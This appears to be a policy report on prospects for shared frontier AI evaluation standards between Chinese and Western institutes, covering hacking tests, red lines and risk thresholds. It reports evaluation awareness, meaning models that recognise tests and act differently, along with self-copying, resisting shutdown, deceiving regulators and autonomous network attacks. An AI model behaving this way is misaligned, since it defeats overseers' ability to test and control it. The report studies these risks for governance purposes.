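# Prospects for shared frontier AI evaluation standards between China and Western institutes

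## What China and Western institutes would have to share, and who would share it

Frontier AI evaluation is the structured testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models) to find out what they can do, what they tend to do, and what users can get them to do despite their safeguards. Developers test their own models this way. Governments joined them in late 2023, when Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that study or test advanced AI for risk. China presented its counterpart, a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. Institutions on both sides study some of the same dangers, including AI-assisted hacking and help with biological weapons. It is harder to say whether they could also test in the same way, agree on which findings are alarming, and rely on each other's work,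 partly because people use "shared evaluation" to mean quite different things.

### The parts of an evaluation

A hacking test from July 2026 shows how much goes into a single score. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment. In one exercise, the model attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

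That "one in ten" depends on choices the testers made beforehand, starting with the version of the model, since one product name can cover several versions. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, finished the same network in 3 of 10 attempts. Some weeks later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the model) finished it in 6 of 10. Safeguards are part of the version too. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes ran the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, a setting the public does not get.

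Both sides would also have to share the task set. The Last Ones is a single long task, and its design limits what a score can mean because the network has no active defenders, a model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the builders included a path to the goal. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark (a standardised set of test tasks) from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the model has to turn each into a working attack.

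The testers also choose the model's instructions, the software that lets it run commands (the scaffold), and its budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, the budget was 100 million tokens per attempt, and UK AISI expects that scores would keep rising with a larger one. To compare models over time, the institute caps shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, though it acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do.

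The number of attempts matters because a model usually behaves differently from one attempt to the next. Suppose Kimi K3's true success rate on the network is one in ten. A second laboratory that repeated the ten attempts under identical conditions would see no successes about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and could then report in good faith that the model cannot do the task.

The scoring rule can affect how models compare as much as the attempts do. Kimi K3 got about 60 per cent as far as the leading US models when scored by average steps, with the US models reaching step 28.5. But it completed takeovers only about a sixth as often as the best models, which finish in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10.

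The last item is the judgment that testers draw from the score. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if somebody directs it and gives it network access. UK AISI had used almost the same sentence for Mythos Preview after it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The wording seems to depend on whether a model has ever finished the attack, and gives little indication of how reliably it does so. The joint assessment also does not name a score at which Moonshot should have held the model back.

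### Method, threshold and result

The *method* is how to test, and it covers everything in this example up to and including the scoring rule. The *threshold* is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or an authority must act. The *result* is what the test found. Fully sharing a result means that one side relies on the other's test without repeating it. Two parties can share any one of these without sharing the other two.

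Z.ai, a Chinese developer, and two Western governments have used the same benchmark, ExploitBench, but they have no common threshold. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's score on it when it brought out the model in August 2026, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. It also judged the model good enough at hacking to delay releasing its weights, the parameters that anyone can download and run once they are public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a delay of two weeks for testing and stronger controls. Z.ai itself decided to wait and for how long. Western institutes have not agreed on a threshold among themselves either. Their international network, NAAIMES, published a guide to good testing practice in July 2026 that expressly leaves out the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026).

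Two assessments can use the same benchmark and still report different scores for the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, while the joint British and American assessment two weeks later gives it 24 per cent.

A shared threshold can give different results if institutes test for it differently. Suppose Beijing and Washington both forbade the release of any model able to take over an undefended company network unaided. If one country's institute allowed ten attempts and 100 million tokens, and the other's allowed a single attempt and 2.5 million tokens, Kimi K3 would be barred in the first country and very probably allowed in the second. The red lines that Chinese and Western scientists have signed together have a similar problem. They name outcomes that an AI system must never reach, such as copying itself without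 human approval, but they don't specify which test would show that a model is getting close.

An institute can also share a result without sharing the method. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 41.7 per cent on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. A ministry in another country can rely on that figure but cannot rerun the test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that an executive order of June 2026 directs US security agencies to measure advanced hacking ability against a classified benchmark that also determines which models the scheme covers. A foreign partner could at most receive the result.

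Of the three, the method looks easiest to share, since anyone can use a public benchmark without permission. Relying on a result is harder because it requires trusting a laboratory one does not control. In the Kimi K3 case, the British and American institutes shared both methods and results with each other. The assessment of this Chinese model names no Chinese institution as a participant.

### Terms from trade and diplomacy

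Much of the vocabulary comes from governments' long experience of sharing tests for products such as electrical goods. A *standard* is a published, agreed specification of terms, methods or requirements, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. For example, a text that fixed the token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule for tests like The Last Ones would be a standard if a standards body adopted it. *Conformity assessment* is checking, by test, inspection or audit, that something meets a standard. *Accreditation* is an authorised body's formal confirmation that a laboratory is competent to run particular tests. Under *mutual recognition*, each side accepts the other's test results or certificates without repeating the work.

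Frontier evaluation is at an early stage in this process. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its early 2026 request for comments on draft guidance for benchmark tests, CAISI described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Until they do, accreditors will have few agreed practices to assess evaluators against.

*Track I* talks are official talks between governments. *Track II* talks are unofficial talks between experts, who may influence their governments but cannot make commitments on their behalf.

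### The bodies on each side

Ten organisations matter most. The table gives their position in late 2026.

| Body | Country | Legal form | Tests models itself? | Can compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | United States | Unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | Yes | No; developers take part voluntarily |
| UK AISI | United Kingdom | Research body inside the government's science and technology department | Yes | No |
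| EU AI Office | European Union | Part of the European Commission | It may, directly or through outside experts | Yes; the EU AI Act provides for information demands and fines |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Singapore | Government-backed institute built on a university research centre | Yes | No |
| CnAISDA | China | Network of existing institutions | No, but several members do | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Government-backed research institution | Yes | No |
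| CAICT (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) | China | Think tank within the industry ministry | Yes | No, though it has influence over industry |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | China | Research institute linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes; still building capacity | No |
| TC260 | China | Committee of the national standards body | No; it writes standards | Not directly; the internet regulator can enforce them |
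| Concordia AI | China | Independent social enterprise | Yes | No |

Only the EU AI Office has its own legal power over developers. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who know how to test frontier models have no power to give orders, and the agencies with that power lack the skill to test.

CAISI is the clearest case. It works through voluntary agreements with five developers, according to MeriTalk: Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the last three of which signed in May 2026. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Its budget of $10 million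 a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials also told AP that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A Chinese institute looking for a partner would have reason to wonder who in Washington could sign an agreement.

The difficulty on the Chinese side is different, because CnAISDA claims to represent the country but the laboratories belong to its members. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account of CnAISDA's July 2026 workshop in Shanghai, describes the network as "representing China" in exchanges with institutes abroad. Among the members, CAICT runs a test platform called Fangsheng, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory runs another, OpenCompass. The laboratory also wrote SALAD-Bench, whose questions cover help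 with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, as IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* sets out. An agreement with CnAISDA to run a test like The Last Ones on both sides would therefore have to specify which member does the work.

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, gives standards their legal force. Companies must file generative AI models with it before public launch, and the models must meet its standards. TC260 prepares standards in this field. In May 2026 its AI safety group brought together more than 200 organisations and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

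### Reasons to share tests, and reasons not to

The most practical reason to share is to avoid duplicated work. CAISI and UK AISI have each tested GLM-5.2 separately, and their results roughly agree. CAISI found the model's hacking ability similar to that of a US model released four months earlier, while UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent Chinese open models four to seven months behind the frontier.

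A common method would help outsiders see why testers disagree. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI, using its own private test, measured it well below the older Opus 4.6. Without a common test, outsiders can't tell how much of that gap comes from the model and how much from the choice of tasks.

Each side also has reason to fear the other's accidents. Anyone in the world can run a model once its weights are public, and CAISI points out that whoever hosts such a model can get around its safeguards. So a careless test in Beijing or San Francisco is a problem for hospitals and power companies everywhere. Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua University computer scientist who opened the Shanghai workshop, argued there that open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations build trust.

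However, a test loses value as it spreads, because models learn questions that circulate widely. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the US company Scale AI gives this as the reason for withholding the data of DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company developed with CAISSI. Sharing a good hacking test also reveals what its developers know about attack. The US government has been cautious even with its own public. It finalised a voluntary testing framework for frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

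Rivalry is also part of the centre's mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the centre's tasks. That mandate is better suited to testing Chinese models than to testing alongside Chinese colleagues.

The two sides also mean different things by safety. According to China Media Project, Chinese standards that took effect in November 2025 require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. No Western institute could adopt the whole list, but it wouldn't need to in order to run The Last Ones, which tests whether a model can take over a network, regardless of the model's politics.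 Common ground is most plausible in fields like cybersecurity. CAISSI's task list focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the September 2025 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers misuse in the same fields.

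## What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on evaluation

Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have tried to write down what they agree on about testing, mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting of this Track II series on 31 October 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit. Each of the first four meetings ended in a signed statement.

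At the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, the signatories called on governments to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers' information security and model safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They did not specify which dangers auditors should look for. IDAIS (2023) also called for mandatory registration of advanced models and immediate shutdown procedures for unsafe ones. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions (Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence).

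### Five red lines and how to test for them

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), drawn up in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, lists five red lines. More than half of the 24 signatories worked in China, including Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Zhang Peng, head of the company now known as Z.ai. The Western signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. The first two columns below give the red lines. The other two show what existing kinds of test could determine and which words would be unclear to a tester.

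| Red line | What no AI system may do | What a tester could measure | What has no measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Whether a working copy appears on another machine | How much change counts as improvement |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Its choices in staged scenarios | "Unduly", "power" and "influence" |
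| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | How much better people do a related task with the model than without it | "Substantially", and whose ability counts |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Whether it completes an attack on a simulated network unaided | "Serious" losses, since a simulation causes none |
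| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test | "Consistently" |

Replication is the easiest of the five lines to test, because testers only need to check whether a copy runs. The cyber line is harder to apply because its wording can be read in different ways. The scientists wrote that no system should be "able" to execute such attacks. A strict reader could argue that Kimi K3 proved this ability by taking over a simulated network in one of ten attempts, while another could reply that the network had no defenders and nobody lost any money.

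The signatories knew that the red lines still had to be turned into tests, and called for methods to "operationalize" them before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also called for investment in red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and in automated evaluation with human oversight. They put the burden on developers to show convincingly, through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines.

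They also proposed an international audit, but of countries' regulations. Countries whose rules met a global standard would keep access to global markets. Such an audit could find two countries' laws equivalent even though their laboratories still tested in quite different ways.

### Early-warning thresholds

A test showing that a model has crossed a red line may come too late to be of much use. The group therefore added a lower trigger, the *early-warning threshold*, at its September 2024 meeting in Venice. This is a level of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) builds a "Safety Assurance Framework" around these thresholds.

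Under the framework, developers must show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. A model below the early-warning thresholds needs only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer submits a *safety case*, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Independent auditors get enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it. Monitoring continues after release, and the developer should be able to shut the system down safely if it runs outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

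The scientists did not propose figures for early-warning thresholds, either for hacking or for any other capability. If an authority had set the hacking threshold at one completed takeover of an undefended network, Kimi K3 would have crossed it, and Moonshot would have had to make a safety case before release. With a threshold of five takeovers in ten attempts, limited testing would have been enough.

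They also thought testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe, so they wanted safety cases. They seem to have found it hard to settle what a safety case must prove. In the version in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), published just after the meeting, the developer transparently shows "a low probability of harm". In the other published version, the developer provides a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Neither version gives a probability, so two national authorities could accept very different levels of risk and both claim to follow the framework.

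A new international body would first bring national safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration and tripwires (danger signs agreed in advance that trigger a response). Over time, it could set standards and use verification methods to enforce the framework. The scientists accepted that national frameworks might vary, but asked states to work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability". Frameworks are commensurable if their findings fit on a common scale, so that officials in London could tell how serious a finding of high risk in Beijing is. Commensurability would be a difficult starting point while laboratories still test in different ways.

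Several Venice signatories had practical roles in testing or standards. Kwok-Yan Lam ran Singapore's AI Safety Institute, Sebastian Hallensleben chaired the European standards committee for AI, and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao were researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, focused on deception. The signatories declared that some existing systems show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. According to IDAIS, they called for mandatory safety evaluations, red teaming, and monitoring before and after deployment. According to an account on the Chinese portal NetEase, the evaluations were to include third-party assessments. The scientists also wanted "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Most of the Beijing lines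 concern what a system can do, whereas a line about actions requires testing what a model tends to do without being pushed.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT signed in Shanghai, as did two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. No one on the four lists of signatories is listed as affiliated with CAISI, UK AISI or the EU AI Office. So people who test models for the Chinese state have signed the red lines, but their closest Western counterparts have not. IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026 but seems not to have published a statement from it.

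### What a test report should contain

People from Western government institutes contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities. Singapore's government first convened scientists to write it in April 2025, including researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT, Stanford, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out in July 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, all acting in an individual capacity. The Chinese contributors came from CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua, Fudan University, Concordia AI, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, among others. The Western contributors included people from UK AISI, the EU AI Office, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, but nobody from CAISI.

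The second edition comes close to specifying what a test report should contain. Testers should document the version of the system, its environment, the task, how they elicited the model's abilities, the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk. These are largely the choices behind Kimi K3's "one in ten". Laboratories in Shanghai and London could each follow the list now without any agreement between their governments. Their results might still differ, but readers could see where the differences arose.

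The main change in the chapter on evaluating systems concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test and change its behaviour in response. Some frontier models showed it in the year between the two editions. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often wrote that it recognised a test, and concluded that its own tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend). This makes results harder to compare across borders, because two laboratories can follow identical written instructions and still measure different things if a model recognises only one of their tests.

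Casper and Mindermann also acknowledge that testers tend to underestimate danger. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways to break the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use. A foreign authority would therefore have good reason to accept a finding that a model has a harmful capability more readily than a finding that it lacks one.

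The second edition points to new experimental work on loss of control, meaning situations in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Researchers have begun to measure abilities that could precede it, such as self-copying and resisting shutdown, though each result applies only to the model, environment, task and budget tested. Casper and Mindermann still call the field "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", and they list "clear, operationalizable red lines" among the research priorities. The Beijing signatories had asked for such red lines more than two years earlier, and the measures are still missing even though many of the same people have agreed they are needed.

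The third area, secure evaluation infrastructure, concerns how outsiders can examine a model without obtaining a copy of it. Ideally, the tester could not access the model's parameters, and the developer could not learn exactly which tests the tester ran. This arrangement would suit two rival countries well. According to Casper and Mindermann, researchers know that such systems are possible, but what anyone has put into use falls short of this, and they have yet to work out how much access each kind of test requires.

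The 2025 edition had three parts, on assessing risk, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition has a separate part on societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. It also identifies carefully defined risk thresholds as something rival companies and governments may have an interest in sharing.

### Evidence that others can compare and check

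Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the most recent joint effort, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which came out in November. Its Chinese contributors include people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. Its Western contributors include people from the British Standards Institution, the French organisations SaferAI and GPAI Policy Lab, and several British and German universities.

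The host, the World Internet Conference, has close links to the Chinese state. It grew out of an annual gathering in Wuzhen organised by the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. According to a disclaimer, the conclusions do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country. Everyone in the listed writing group is from a Chinese institution or the conference itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh's role shows that a Western scholar was willing to help lead the work, but it is weak evidence that Western contributors endorse each recommendation.

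The first of those recommendations is to coordinate evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable" evidence. The reasoning is that one model can come out differently under different risk categories, benchmarks and red-team tasks. The writers do not define the three adjectives separately, but their proposals suggest a meaning for each:

- For comparable evidence, testers would follow common protocols on risk categories, test conditions and the presentation of results.
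- Interpretable evidence would come with its scope and limits, and would separate what a model can do by itself from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.
- Reviewable evidence would leave a record of who assessed what, what they found and when a review is due.

Distinguishing a model's own abilities from the risk that remains with safeguards on would prevent some disputes. A Chinese laboratory that tested the public versions of the closed US models might well report lower scores than the British and American institutes, which switched off the safeguards for the Kimi K3 comparison, and both sets of scores would be accurate.

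The World Internet Conference proposes starting with exchanges on method and joint evaluations, including joint benchmarks and red teaming under controlled conditions. Suitable fields would be AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), hacking and fraud, critical systems and biosecurity. It leaves mutual recognition of results until last, as something to "gradually explore". This approach is more cautious than the Venice statement and probably more realistic.

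The report also assesses how well 24 countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom, are prepared to govern frontier AI. It does not show how often countries test models together, because joint evaluation appears only in three of the 130 detailed yes-or-no indicators, and the report gives results only for the 22 broader indicators above them. The closest of these 22 is participation in international mechanisms, standards and shared evaluation protocols, on which 14 of the 24 countries have "relatively stable arrangements".

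A country can earn that rating without ever having tested a model with anyone. It needs to take part in multilateral governance, be a participating member of the international standards committee for AI, and meet one further condition, such as hosting a conference. The top tier requires joint evaluation, but the count of 14 combines the top two tiers. The detailed indicators are also likely to miss some joint evaluations, because their listed source is the announcements of the safety institutes' international network. The assessors could overlook a test that a Chinese and a Western laboratory ran outside that network. The indicator for cross-border risk information and joint exercises is a better guide to practical cooperation, and only 7 of the 24 countries reach the same rating on it.

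### The end-2026 deadline

Some of the same scientists have tried to get governments to adopt red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at a high-level UN meeting in September 2025, according to CeSIA (2025).

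It had more than 200 signatories at its launch and more than 300 by July 2026. The Chinese signatories include Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi, as well as two organisations, Z.ai and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Western signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The campaign offers examples of red lines but endorses no specific ones, leaving scientists and diplomats to define them. This makes the call easier to sign but harder to test against. One example would forbid the uncontrolled release of systems that can autonomously carry out a complete attack on "hardened critical infrastructure targets". Kimi K3's takeover of an undefended network clearly would not cross that line, but it arguably would cross the line as worded in Beijing. People who support "a red line on cyberattacks"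 may therefore have quite different tests in mind.

The organisers hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. They hoped the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would then define a list in Geneva in July, and that by the end of the year a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement would open the way to treaty negotiations. By their own account, progress up to July consisted largely of workshops and meetings with diplomats. Six areas of danger came up at every workshop, including hacking, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, which is useful agreement on subjects, though among people who had chosen to attend.

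The Geneva meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* identifies recurring themes including digital divides, capacity, human rights and the protection of children, but not red lines. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part at working level and that its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. The World Internet Conference's November report lists recent multilateral steps but no agreement on red lines. With less than a month left, there is no sign that governments will meet the deadline. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* had predicted an "uphill battle" at the launch.

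### Whether the scientists' words reached governments

Critics can fairly object that the signatories chose themselves and that their statements bind nobody. The agreement is also narrower than the number of documents suggests, because Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four IDAIS statements and the Global Call, and also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Governments learn little when the same four people endorse red lines for the fifth time.

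A common argument is that scientists supply the vocabulary that officials later adopt. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account of the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies. However, he is one of the conveners, and he named no policy.

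The phrase "red lines" may have spread from the scientists to the head of the UN. The Beijing signatories used it in March 2024 for a list of forbidden AI behaviours. Also in China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use red and yellow lines in their risk framework. The organisers of the Global Call, who cite the Beijing statement as a precedent, took the phrase to the UN in September 2025. In July 2026, according to IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Geneva dialogue that red lines were one of four priorities. But "red line" is also ordinary diplomatic language, so Guterres could have picked it up elsewhere. His speech bound no government, and the phrase is missing from the themes that CADE draws from the summary.

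Supporters sometimes claim more than the record shows. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* count Chinese Premier Li Qiang among the leaders who have backed binding international guardrails. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a passage from Li's July 2025 speech in which he called for a global governance framework with "broad consensus" but did not say it should be binding.

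The Beijing and Venice signatories warned of loss of control, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly of loss-of-control risks from AI. DigiChina's *Forum* describes this as his first known mention of them, but casts doubt on whether China's leaders use the term as AI safety researchers do. An essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published the day before Xi's remarks, suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgment and power.

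Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking institutes often treat as separate subjects. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, have worked on a joint glossary of AI terms to reduce such misunderstandings. A glossary can help two testers confirm that they mean the same danger, but they would still have to agree on the task, the number of attempts and the score that should worry them.

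UN News (2026) reports that Guterres urged governments in July to adopt common approaches to testing and risk management. He left them to decide what those approaches should be.

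## Whether one set of risk thresholds could serve both sides

Scientists meeting in Venice proposed early-warning thresholds but left others to set the figures. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have since turned the idea into a procedure in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary model for developers published in July 2025 and updated to version 2.0 in July 2026. The design draws partly on American companies' policies. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out the thinking behind the laboratory's safety work, presented the yellow line, an early-warning threshold, as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's. Both sides now define levels of danger in advance and specify an action for each, but it is less clear that they could use the same levels.

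### How a test result becomes a decision

The Shanghai framework's yellow lines correspond to the early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice. Version 2.0 sets red lines for hacking, biological threats, chemical threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as one of the biological red lines in the 2025 version. Testers check for this capability with question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge useful for making weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical laboratory research. Because a high score shows that a model knows a lot of biology but not that a person would get further with its help, someone still has to judge how far the model lowers the barrier.

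*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers should make that judgment. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote this companion text, published in November 2026, for models whose weights anyone can download. Developers weigh the setting in which the model will run, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment".

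The judgment puts the model in one of three zones, each with its own action:

- In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards.
- In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, or only to approved users.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

The yellow zone is more permissive for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can check users' identities, filter requests and answers, and monitor how people use the model. Publishing the weights removes these controls and leaves little besides the model's safety training, which further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test, before release, what the model can do with its safeguards removed. They also want the threshold at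 which a given ability counts as dangerous to be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

Their example of a cautious release is GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then access widened, and Z.ai published the weights last. The example doesn't include a score that would have stopped the release.

The framework takes a society's resilience into account, which makes common thresholds harder to set. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the same ability can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. Evaluators in London and Beijing could therefore both apply the framework correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same score. A model with published weights also becomes available in every country at once, and the framework leaves open whose resilience should count in that case.

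The Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied the lines to real models. In its first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covered seven areas of risk, no model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research either, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. An update with the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) concentrated on five areas.

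### The Western triggers

Western developers mostly set their own thresholds. In their policies, they commonly promise to stop deploying a model if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, according to METR (2025), a US non-profit that tests AI models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that nearly all published company policies set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers these dangers as well as loss of control and harmful manipulation, which makes its list almost identical to Shanghai's.

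The table compares the wording. The company entries come from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both from spring 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the same versions with the EU code. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Danger | Framework | Trigger | Measure | Required action |
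|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Shanghai | The model lowers barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents | Question sets on biology and laboratory work | Yellow zone: extra safeguards and approval. Red zone: limits on development or release |
| Biology | OpenAI ("High" level) | It gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Comparison with the tools available in 2021 | Sufficient safeguards before release |
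| Biology | Anthropic | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | Tests built around likely routes to harm | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights |
| Hacking | Shanghai | It enables attacks that could threaten public safety or national security | Hacking exercises | As for biology |
| Hacking | OpenAI ("High" level) | It automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Hacking exercises and simulated networks | Sufficient safeguards before release |
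| Hacking | Anthropic | No formal trigger in version 2.2 | Continued assessment | None fixed in advance |
| Loss of control | Shanghai | It could escape human control in ways that threaten public safety | Tests of self-copying, deception and uncontrolled AI research | As for biology |
| Loss of control | OpenAI ("High" level) | It helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Comparison with researchers' output in 2024 | Tighter security |
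| Loss of control | Anthropic | It can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | Research and engineering tasks | Tighter security and a written case on the risk of misaligned behaviour |
| All of these | EU code | A tier of risk that the provider defines in advance | Measurable capabilities | The provider goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable |

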